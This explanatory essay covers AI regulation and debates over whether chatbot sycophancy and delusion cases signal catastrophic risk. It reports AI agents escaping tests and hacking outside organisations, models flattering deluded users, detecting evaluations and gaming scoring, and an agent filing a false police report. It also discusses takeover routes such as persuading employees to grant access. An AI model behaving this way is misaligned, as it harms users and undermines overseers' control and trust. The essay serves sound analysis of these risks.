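In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions help to explain why, since a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside them. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

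In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models.

State chatbot laws, including SB 243, have spread in a similar way. New York's came earlier, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first with protections tailored to minors. Operators do not have to file reports until July 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how the law is working. Even then the figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise in crisis referrals could mean either that more users were suicidal or that the company had become better at noticing them.

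### Manipulation in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation in two places. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, provided that three further conditions hold:

1. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
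2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

These bans protect adults as well as children and require no minimum number of victims. They could in principle apply to a chatbot that talks a psychotic user out of taking medication. The company's obvious defence would be that nobody designed the chatbot to manipulate. The European Commission partly anticipated this in its February 2025 guidelines, which recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance by gaming human feedback. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the chatbot changed the user's decision, and no public case appears to have tested the point.

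The rules for general-purpose models also cover manipulation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this, and companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A provider using its chatbot to sway an election would fit this description much better than a chatbot agreeing with one man's theory of mathematics.

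The code's rules on reporting incidents are broader. Signatories must report a death linked to their model within 10 days, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. A hospital admission for psychosis might therefore count if the company had good reason to think its model was responsible. California's SB 53 would not require a report on the same case.

The two parts of the Act also have different enforcers and penalties. National authorities enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission supervises general-purpose models and, since August 2026, has been able to fine their developers up to €15 million or 3%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million for banned manipulation and €300 million for failing to manage systemic risk.

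So far, the Commission's best-known actions under the Act concern loss of control. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month. Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

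### The attorneys general and "delusional outputs"

In the United States, officials have mostly used older consumer law. On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI, and gave them until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. Two Democrats and two Republicans led the group, from Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

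In their letter, the Attorneys General (2025) demanded action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. This definition has little to do with delusion in the psychiatric sense, since it would cover a wrong date in a history lesson. They also wrote that such outputs had harmed people with no prior vulnerability, citing press reports and lawsuits. That claim is stronger than the clinical evidence supports.

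The letter's 16 demands are more precise and include safety tests before release, independent audits that regulators can review, a public log of incidents, and recalls of products if the company cannot stop their dangerous outputs. The attorneys general also wanted outside researchers to be able to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. They wanted companies to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions and to protect employees who raise concerns about sycophancy. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, but sycophancy alone would not qualify as one.

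The letter had no legal force, but its signatories warned that companies might already be breaking state law. Six of the signatories later sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and the other five in October.

By then, the states were combining the two concerns. The October complaints also covered "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida had gone further in September, asking a judge to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, Stan reported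 in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has also moved from one concern to the other. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A year later it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. In October 2026 it demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

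### A consumer-law suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. The non-profits asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

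Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs list five such practices: developing AI that improves itself, developing AI at or above human level, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also call this conduct a public nuisance. They cite as evidence the July hack, later incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, and warnings from the companies' own executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

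No court has yet ruled on this theory. An executive's estimate of future danger does not prove that a present business practice is unlawful, and a judge may think the legislature should decide whether to halt an industry. The recent hacks give the plaintiffs more concrete evidence.

They must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if a business practice threatens its existing mission and forces it to spend resources in response. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim dangers from advanced models made them divert resources from other planned work. The ruling probably explains why they make this claim. If true, it would be an example of one concern drawing effort from another, but it is weak evidence because the plaintiffs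 had a legal reason to make it.

The people involved are better evidence that the two concerns are compatible. Matthew Platkin, who filed the complaint, co-led the letter on delusional outputs a year earlier, when he was New Jersey's attorney general. A group known for its work on children's safety is now suing over loss of control.

Lawsuits can't settle the question of resources, though. A state can add claims about rogue agents to a complaint about suicide with little extra work. The eight October suits were also coordinated, shared the same lawyers and contained long identical passages, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent decisions would be.

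### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

Company frameworks show more directly which dangers a developer thinks could justify withholding a model. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade through text as just within the "medium" range, which was low enough for release.

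On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories. Under the revised criteria, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

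The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic began nine days later. Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have prevented it, because the old tests measured whether a model could change someone's mind, not whether it would agree with a mistaken user. But the new definition of severity made such gaps more likely, because harm to individual users would rarely count as severe.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It described this as a capability that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The same revision expanded the company's approach to models that might resist human control, so the framework now covers both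 dangers.

Both companies have signed the European code. OpenAI therefore agreed in July 2025 to assess harmful manipulation for European regulators, three months after it dropped persuasion from its own list. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which includes manipulation.

A model can pass a test for mass manipulation and still affirm an individual's delusions. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for harmful manipulation. A month later, the same model often treated a deluded user's beliefs as true in the simulation test by Nicholls and colleagues.

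### Mental-health tests

Companies have mostly covered mental health in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, and left it out of their catastrophic-risk frameworks. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard tests for future models. Its system cards have reported scores for both since GPT-5.1.

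A law that required companies to test how their chatbots respond to suicide risk, without specifying the type of test, would let them choose the easiest one. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in December 2025, varied by test. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In invented conversations with several turns, the figure was 86%. When it took over real conversations that an older Claude model had already handled badly, the figure was 70%.

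The mental-health tests also carry less weight in release decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model with "high" capability in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release, but the mental-health scores had no published pass mark. SB 53 widens this difference because it penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and it defines a framework only as a plan for catastrophic risks. A company could therefore abandon a promise about psychosis without violating that part of the law.

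### Where one rule could serve both

Incident reporting is the easiest tool to use for both concerns. An engineer who finds that a model has deceived its testers and one who finds that it has encouraged a user's delusion both need somewhere to report it, a deadline and protection from retaliation. The European code comes closest to this, since it covers harm to a single person's mental health as well as loss of control. Deciding what to report is harder. A hacked server usually leaves technical evidence, while a company may never learn that a user went to hospital. A reporting rule for delusions would therefore work better if doctors and families could also file reports. SB 53 lets members of the public report only the critical incidents it defines.

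Independent audits could also serve both concerns, because both require access to the model, its training records and the company's internal warnings. But they require different expertise, and a team that can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus may not recognise mania in a chat log. A mandate that specified only "safety" would let a company choose the auditors whose questions it preferred.

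The timing of pre-release tests matters as much as their content. OpenAI's agents escaped while it was testing them, so a test just before public release would have come too late. Catastrophic risk therefore calls for checks earlier in development. A sycophantic model does harm only once people use it, and may not show the problem until a conversation has lasted for days, so checks for delusions need to continue after release. The recalls that the attorneys general demanded suit this problem well, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But a recall is little help if a model has copied itself elsewhere or someone has already used it to design a weapon.

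Thresholds based on training compute or user age each suit one concern better than the other. Training compute is a reasonable first guide to whether a model could help with a cyberattack, but larger models were not reliably safer for deluded users in tests by Moore and colleagues, and a small companion chatbot can still harm someone who relies on it. Age limits can protect a 13-year-old from a romantic chatbot, but they miss most of the adults in the psychiatric records and do nothing about an agent that escapes with no user present.

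The sharpest conflict would come if a court granted the freeze that the non-profits want. In tests, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. If a judge had stopped new models in the summer of 2025, people might still be talking to GPT-4o. A freeze could avoid this by exempting updates that only make an existing model safer, but deciding which updates qualify would again require tests for both kinds of harm.

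## Whether current harms are evidence about catastrophic risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that chatbot-related delusions are an early sign of a failure that would be fatal in a much stronger AI. The cases support part of this argument, because chatbots behaved in ways that their developers had not intended and were slow to stop. They are much weaker evidence that a stronger system would seek power over people. Persuasion trials are relevant to whether an AI could get people to help it, which is a separate question. Some researchers also worry that many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe without a sudden takeover.

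### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which they wrote in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five steps:

1. Chatbots can state that feeding a person's delusions is wrong, and can describe how to avoid it.
2. They feed delusions anyway.
3. Developers tried for months to stop this, while the press criticised them, and the behaviour continued.
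4. Training therefore does not reliably give a model the aims its developers intend. It produces rough substitutes that can come apart from those aims in new situations.
5. In a system far more capable than people, that gap would be fatal, because nobody could correct the system or stop it.

Soares applied the argument to Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. He said ChatGPT's creators never intended it to treat a teenager that way, and called the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AIs became smarter. According to Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025), he wants a global ban on progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at every task.

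The number of people harmed is irrelevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They accept that chatbots have also done a lot of good, and they do not claim that small harms now must lead to large ones later. They imagine a man called John, who agrees that it is dangerous to flatter people on the edge of psychosis, but then tells friends in that state that they are geniuses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would be foolish to give John enormous power, even if those friends would have become ill anyway.

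This avoids the hardest problem in the clinical evidence, which is that doctors can't tell whether Ms A would have become psychotic without ChatGPT. The argument depends only on what ChatGPT wrote, which the logs record. The comparison with John has a different weakness, because a chatbot's behaviour depends much more than a person's on its instructions and the conversation so far. The way John treats his friends is some guide to how he would use power, since a person's character is fairly stable, but a chatbot's conduct as a companion may be a poor guide to its conduct in another job.

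### Whether the models know better

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Gemini ended Allan Brooks's belief in his discovery, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that it entered the same kind of delusional conversation when *New York Times* journalists tested it. A model that recognises a delusion in a new conversation may still go along with one that has built up over a long exchange.

A chatbot that can describe mania accurately may still harm a manic user, either because it fails to recognize the mania or because it recognizes it and acts harmfully anyway. Current harms often seem to come from failures of recognition. Some models mistook delusional conversations for fiction, and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies when it had more evidence that the user was ill. Such failures should become rarer as models improve. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on something more like the other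 case, in which a system recognizes the harm and causes it anyway.

The same cases are a problem for some critics of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) contends that language models understand morality well enough to avoid following a badly worded goal to a terrible conclusion. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone alive a tumour to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But GPT-4o is also the model in most of the known delusion cases, so its good answers to hypothetical questions were a poor guide to how it would treat people in long conversations.

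### How hard the developers tried

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, ChatGPT was still flattering users, despite OpenAI's fixes in the spring and the release of GPT-5. They infer that developers could not control the behaviour.

OpenAI may have had mixed feelings about removing sycophancy. It acknowledged in its GPT-5 announcement that less sycophancy can mean less satisfied users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Selling a sycophantic model because customers ask for it doesn't show that a company is unable to build a less sycophantic one.

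Later results also weaken this step. By December 2025, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded far more safely to a deluded user than those from Google and xAI. If nobody knew how to fix the problem, all four companies' models should have done about equally badly. The differences suggest that priorities and effort mattered a good deal. A company with poor priorities could also release a dangerous system, but these differences are evidence about how companies behave, and only indirectly about what training can achieve.

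### Approval or alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares describe today's models as "weird, alien entities" with drives only loosely related to what their makers want. A more ordinary explanation is that training on people's approval taught the models to agree. In that case, training produced exactly what it rewarded, and their makers chose the wrong reward.

The explanations make different predictions. If models flatter users because training rewards approval, flattery should increase when developers give more weight to users' ratings, which is what OpenAI believes happened in April 2025. It should also be most common where people like it. A chatbot's claims to be conscious or to have a secret mission are harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious that many raters would reward them. But a model could have learned them from science fiction and spiritual writing in its training data, and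 produced them for users who steered the conversation that way. Because strange behaviour has so many possible causes, it isn't good evidence of an alien drive.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that if ChatGPT were pursuing a general goal of getting people to affirm strange ideas, it might persuade a hedge fund manager under its influence to pay vulnerable people to talk with it. It doesn't do this, and they accept that no chatbot yet shows a consistent, strategic preference of that kind.

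The ordinary explanation is still worrying. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a series of lectures in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, both men warned that this kind of training rewards a model for getting a high score and does not teach it to help people. Models are now learning to game the scoring. On this account, a chatbot that flatters a user to get a thumbs-up has much the same problem as an agent that fakes a result to pass a test. A much more capable system might find that the surest way to get a high score is to deceive the people who assign it or to take control of the scoring.

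Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

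Those forecasts rest mainly on how fast AI is improving and how poorly prepared companies and governments are, so chatbot delusions add little evidence for them. Sycophancy may be quite fixable today, but that wouldn't show that the same methods will work later. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

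### What an improvement can show

Newer models from some companies respond much better to deluded users. This is consistent with the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares predicted it. They expected embarrassed companies to suppress the visible symptom, and other odd behaviour to appear elsewhere, until models became smart enough to fake whatever their engineers wanted to see.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has suggested three ways to read the improvement:

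- Developers have got the message, their training against the problem works, and it will go on getting better.
- Developers take roughly the biggest risks they can without causing a public backlash, so they deal with each problem only after it has hurt people.
- Newer models are better at guessing when someone is testing or watching them, so they manipulate people less often but more selectively.

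The results for OpenAI and Anthropic fit the optimistic reading. The backlash reading fits OpenAI's lack of any release test for sycophancy before April 2025, and would also explain why some companies improved more than others. The selective manipulation reading is the hardest to check. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's statement in Toronto that models can detect tests and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for. But nobody has shown that this explains the better treatment of deluded users. The messages in *DelusionEval* came from real conversations, which should make them harder to recognise as a test than an invented script.

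A rough calculation shows how little the improvement can settle. Take someone who thinks two views equally likely. On the "hidden aims" view, training leaves models with unintended aims and patches only cover them up. On the "ordinary fault" view, better training really does remove the problem. Say that months of failure had a 90% chance of happening on the first view and 60% on the second. The later improvement had an 80% chance on the first view, since its supporters expected patches, and 95% on the second. Then

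odds of hidden aims = 1 × (90 ÷ 60) × (80 ÷ 95) ≈ 1.26 to 1,

or about 56%. The whole episode has barely changed this person's mind. The percentages are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. A theory that allows for both months of failure and a later repair can't gain much from the failure or lose much from the repair.

A model's behaviour in situations its developers never trained it for would be more informative. If patches only hide the problem, a model that has learned not to feed delusions should still go wrong in such situations. It might encourage a gambler's "system" or a dangerous fast. Good behaviour across many of them, in private conversations as well as tests, would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, particularly if it continued as models became more capable. If that result had a 20% chance on the hidden aims view and a 70% chance on the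 other, the 56% probability of the hidden aims view would fall to about 27%. New kinds of harm after every fix would raise it.

Their one remaining argument would be that a clever enough model could behave well everywhere until it had gained people's trust. Behavioural tests alone cannot rule that out. Evidence against it would have to come from research that traces how the network inside a model produces its responses.

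### From a flawed chatbot to a catastrophe

Delusion cases help least with the final step. Thorstad points out that arguments for catastrophe often run together three claims:

- Power would help a system to achieve many different goals.
- Many systems will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A small misalignment may be harmless, as when a system places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything people stand to lose. Thorstad finds no known example of a goal going wrong in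 a new situation that comes close to this.

In the delusion cases, the chatbots fitted their replies to the user, and the logs contain no sign of a plan that extended beyond the conversation. Soares thinks that a system slightly off target becomes more dangerous as it becomes smarter. That is plausible if the system has a lasting goal, because it will find more ways to reach it. If it only produces replies that please people, more intelligence could make it more harmful by making its flattery more convincing, or less harmful by helping it recognise that a user is ill. The AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations in 2026 are more relevant to catastrophic risk than the delusion cases, because they pursued a task through a series of actions that nobody had authorised.

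### Persuasion as a route to takeover

Persuasion matters to the argument for a different reason. A program in a data centre depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, and people can switch it off. Unless it could do everything with hacked computers and robots, it would need some people to help it and others to leave it alone. Christiano argued that a hostile AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. According to Gibbs, he said that if a government tried to shut the AI down, the AI could confuse ordinary people about whether it, the government or a technology company was at fault. In a scenario from Soares and Yudkowsky's book, an AI called Sable also manipulates people on its way to superintelligence.

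The trials give some support to this worry, since AI beat champion debaters and changed people's actions as well as their opinions. The participants were mostly ordinary adults, so an AI would not need to look for lonely or ill people.

But most of the effect faded, and hidden persuasion barely worked. The AI also no longer outperformed the debaters once it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, which suggests that it had no technique that people couldn't resist. An AI that had to secretly persuade most of a country to support it would probably fail with the methods tested so far.

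But a takeover might require only a few people in the right jobs. Imagine that 200 employees could each give an AI access to outside computers, and that it has a 1% chance of winning over any one of them. The chance that it succeeds with at least one is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Now suppose the company divides the employees into 100 fixed pairs and requires both members of a pair to approve access. The AI's chance of winning over a given pair is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and its chance of winning over at least one of the 100 pairs is about 1%. This assumes that each person decides independently, which would be optimistic if the AI could persuade one member of a pair to help persuade the other. Even so, a simple rule like this could give a lot of protection against an AI that is persuasive but not irresistible.

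The trials can't establish whether 1% is a realistic figure, because they measured average changes in opinion and small acts such as signing a petition. Betraying an employer is a much bigger step. The delusion cases are more informative about rare, extreme reactions. ChatGPT led Brooks to contact security agencies about a nonexistent discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares count such cases as a small amount of evidence that AI could manipulate healthy people, though some of the people involved had risk factors that press reports may have missed.

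The protests that brought back GPT-4o are another hint, because they show that users can become attached enough to a model to make it harder for a company to retire it. The protests can be explained by people liking GPT-4o, some for good reasons, and asking to keep it. This explanation is simpler than describing the episode as a model resisting shutdown, as some people have, because it doesn't require the model to have had a plan. But a future system that did plan to avoid shutdown could benefit from the same loyalty.

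The trials and the delusion cases each cover only part of the danger. In the trials, researchers chose the aim and instructed the AI to persuade. In the delusion cases, nobody instructed the chatbot to mislead anyone, but it wasn't using people to achieve anything. AISI's October 2026 account of a model that pressured a real software maintainer during a security test comes closer to showing an AI using people to achieve an aim without being instructed to.

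### Many small harms instead of one takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares treat current harms as evidence about a future catastrophe. Others think these harms could help cause one, in which case the size of the harms matters a great deal.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly seizes control, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society for years until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, AI assistants have been manipulating people with personal propaganda, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash,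 people are too suspicious of each other to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, manipulation does harm early on by leaving people unable to agree on what is happening or whom to believe. This can happen even if nobody ever builds a system whose goal is to destroy humanity.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can become global, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Her scenario also ends with an enormous cyberattack, which would be a disaster even for a well-functioning society, so it is hard to tell how much the years of manipulation contributed.

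*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that needs no trigger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. At the extreme, people might be unable to secure food and shelter.

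Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the subject of chatbot delusions when they discuss culture. Few people can get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, but an AI companion can supply all three at any hour. AI could also try out huge numbers of messages and keep the ones that best exploit human weaknesses. In the past, an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. The researchers fear that this limit would weaken if AIs could create and spread harmful ideas without human help.

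Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern that spread partly through AI, though they say the actual harm was small. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and developers later trained new models on text that included the character. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

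On this account, eliminating sycophancy in chatbots would not be enough, because an honest and well-behaved companion could still replace human company. Akbulut and colleagues found that some chatbot users were slightly reluctant to ask other people for advice, which is the kind of change that gradual disempowerment would involve.

### Whether societies correct themselves

Both gradual accounts depend on harms building up faster than people can repair them. In an invented example, AI removes 5% of a society's resilience each year. If nobody repairs anything, only 36% is left after 20 years (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). But if institutions also repair a fifth of all the damage each year, then

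next year's resilience = 0.95r + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95r),

where r is this year's resilience as a share of the original. It falls for a while and then settles at about 83%. If institutions repair only a twentieth of the damage each year, it settles at about 51%. Whether small harms add up to a catastrophe can therefore depend as much on the rate of repair as on the rate of damage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including feedback that makes the risks worse but none that would limit them, as if societies would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict and resistance, which could change the course of events or reverse it. He also warns that the expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail.

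The response to chatbot delusions is a good example of the resistance he has in mind. By the end of 2025 it had led to lawsuits, a new law in California and safer models from two leading companies.

Jedlička's criticism isn't quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that voting, striking and choosing what to buy will have less influence as institutions come to depend less on people. The events of 2025 can't test that prediction, because those institutions still depended on people. The correction also relied on families who had transcripts and on deaths that newspapers could report. If a billion people each became slightly worse at judging claims, or slightly lonelier, there might be no lawsuits and nothing unusual in hospital records. Researchers would have to measure such changes in the same people over many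 years, which is a good reason to start early.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think AI will take decades to transform society because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. In his slides on the subject, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

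They present this as the median outcome and do not claim to be certain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They mainly advise making society more resilient, so that it can absorb many kinds of accidents and misuse. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

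Chatbot delusions fit this picture fairly well. New products often injure people in ways nobody foresaw, and lawsuits, regulation and better design then reduce the harm. But slow adoption, which is supposed to give society time to adapt, gave little protection here. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to a vast number of users in about a day. Millions of people can start using a general chatbot as a therapist immediately, even though hospitals may take years to approve an AI therapist.

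The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster change, published a reply called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it. Persuasion is most relevant to the last claim, because people operate the controls, and an operator who has come to trust an AI too much may approve something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience partly answers this concern, since a well-designed system would not let one person's bad judgement decide the outcome.

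Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models now, until they are able to slow down safely later, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread while society becomes better at coping with it. Chatbot delusions are poor evidence for choosing between these plans, because people on both sides would have expected the chatbots of 2025 to be unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood that view. The same caution applies to people who moved the other way because of GPT-4o.
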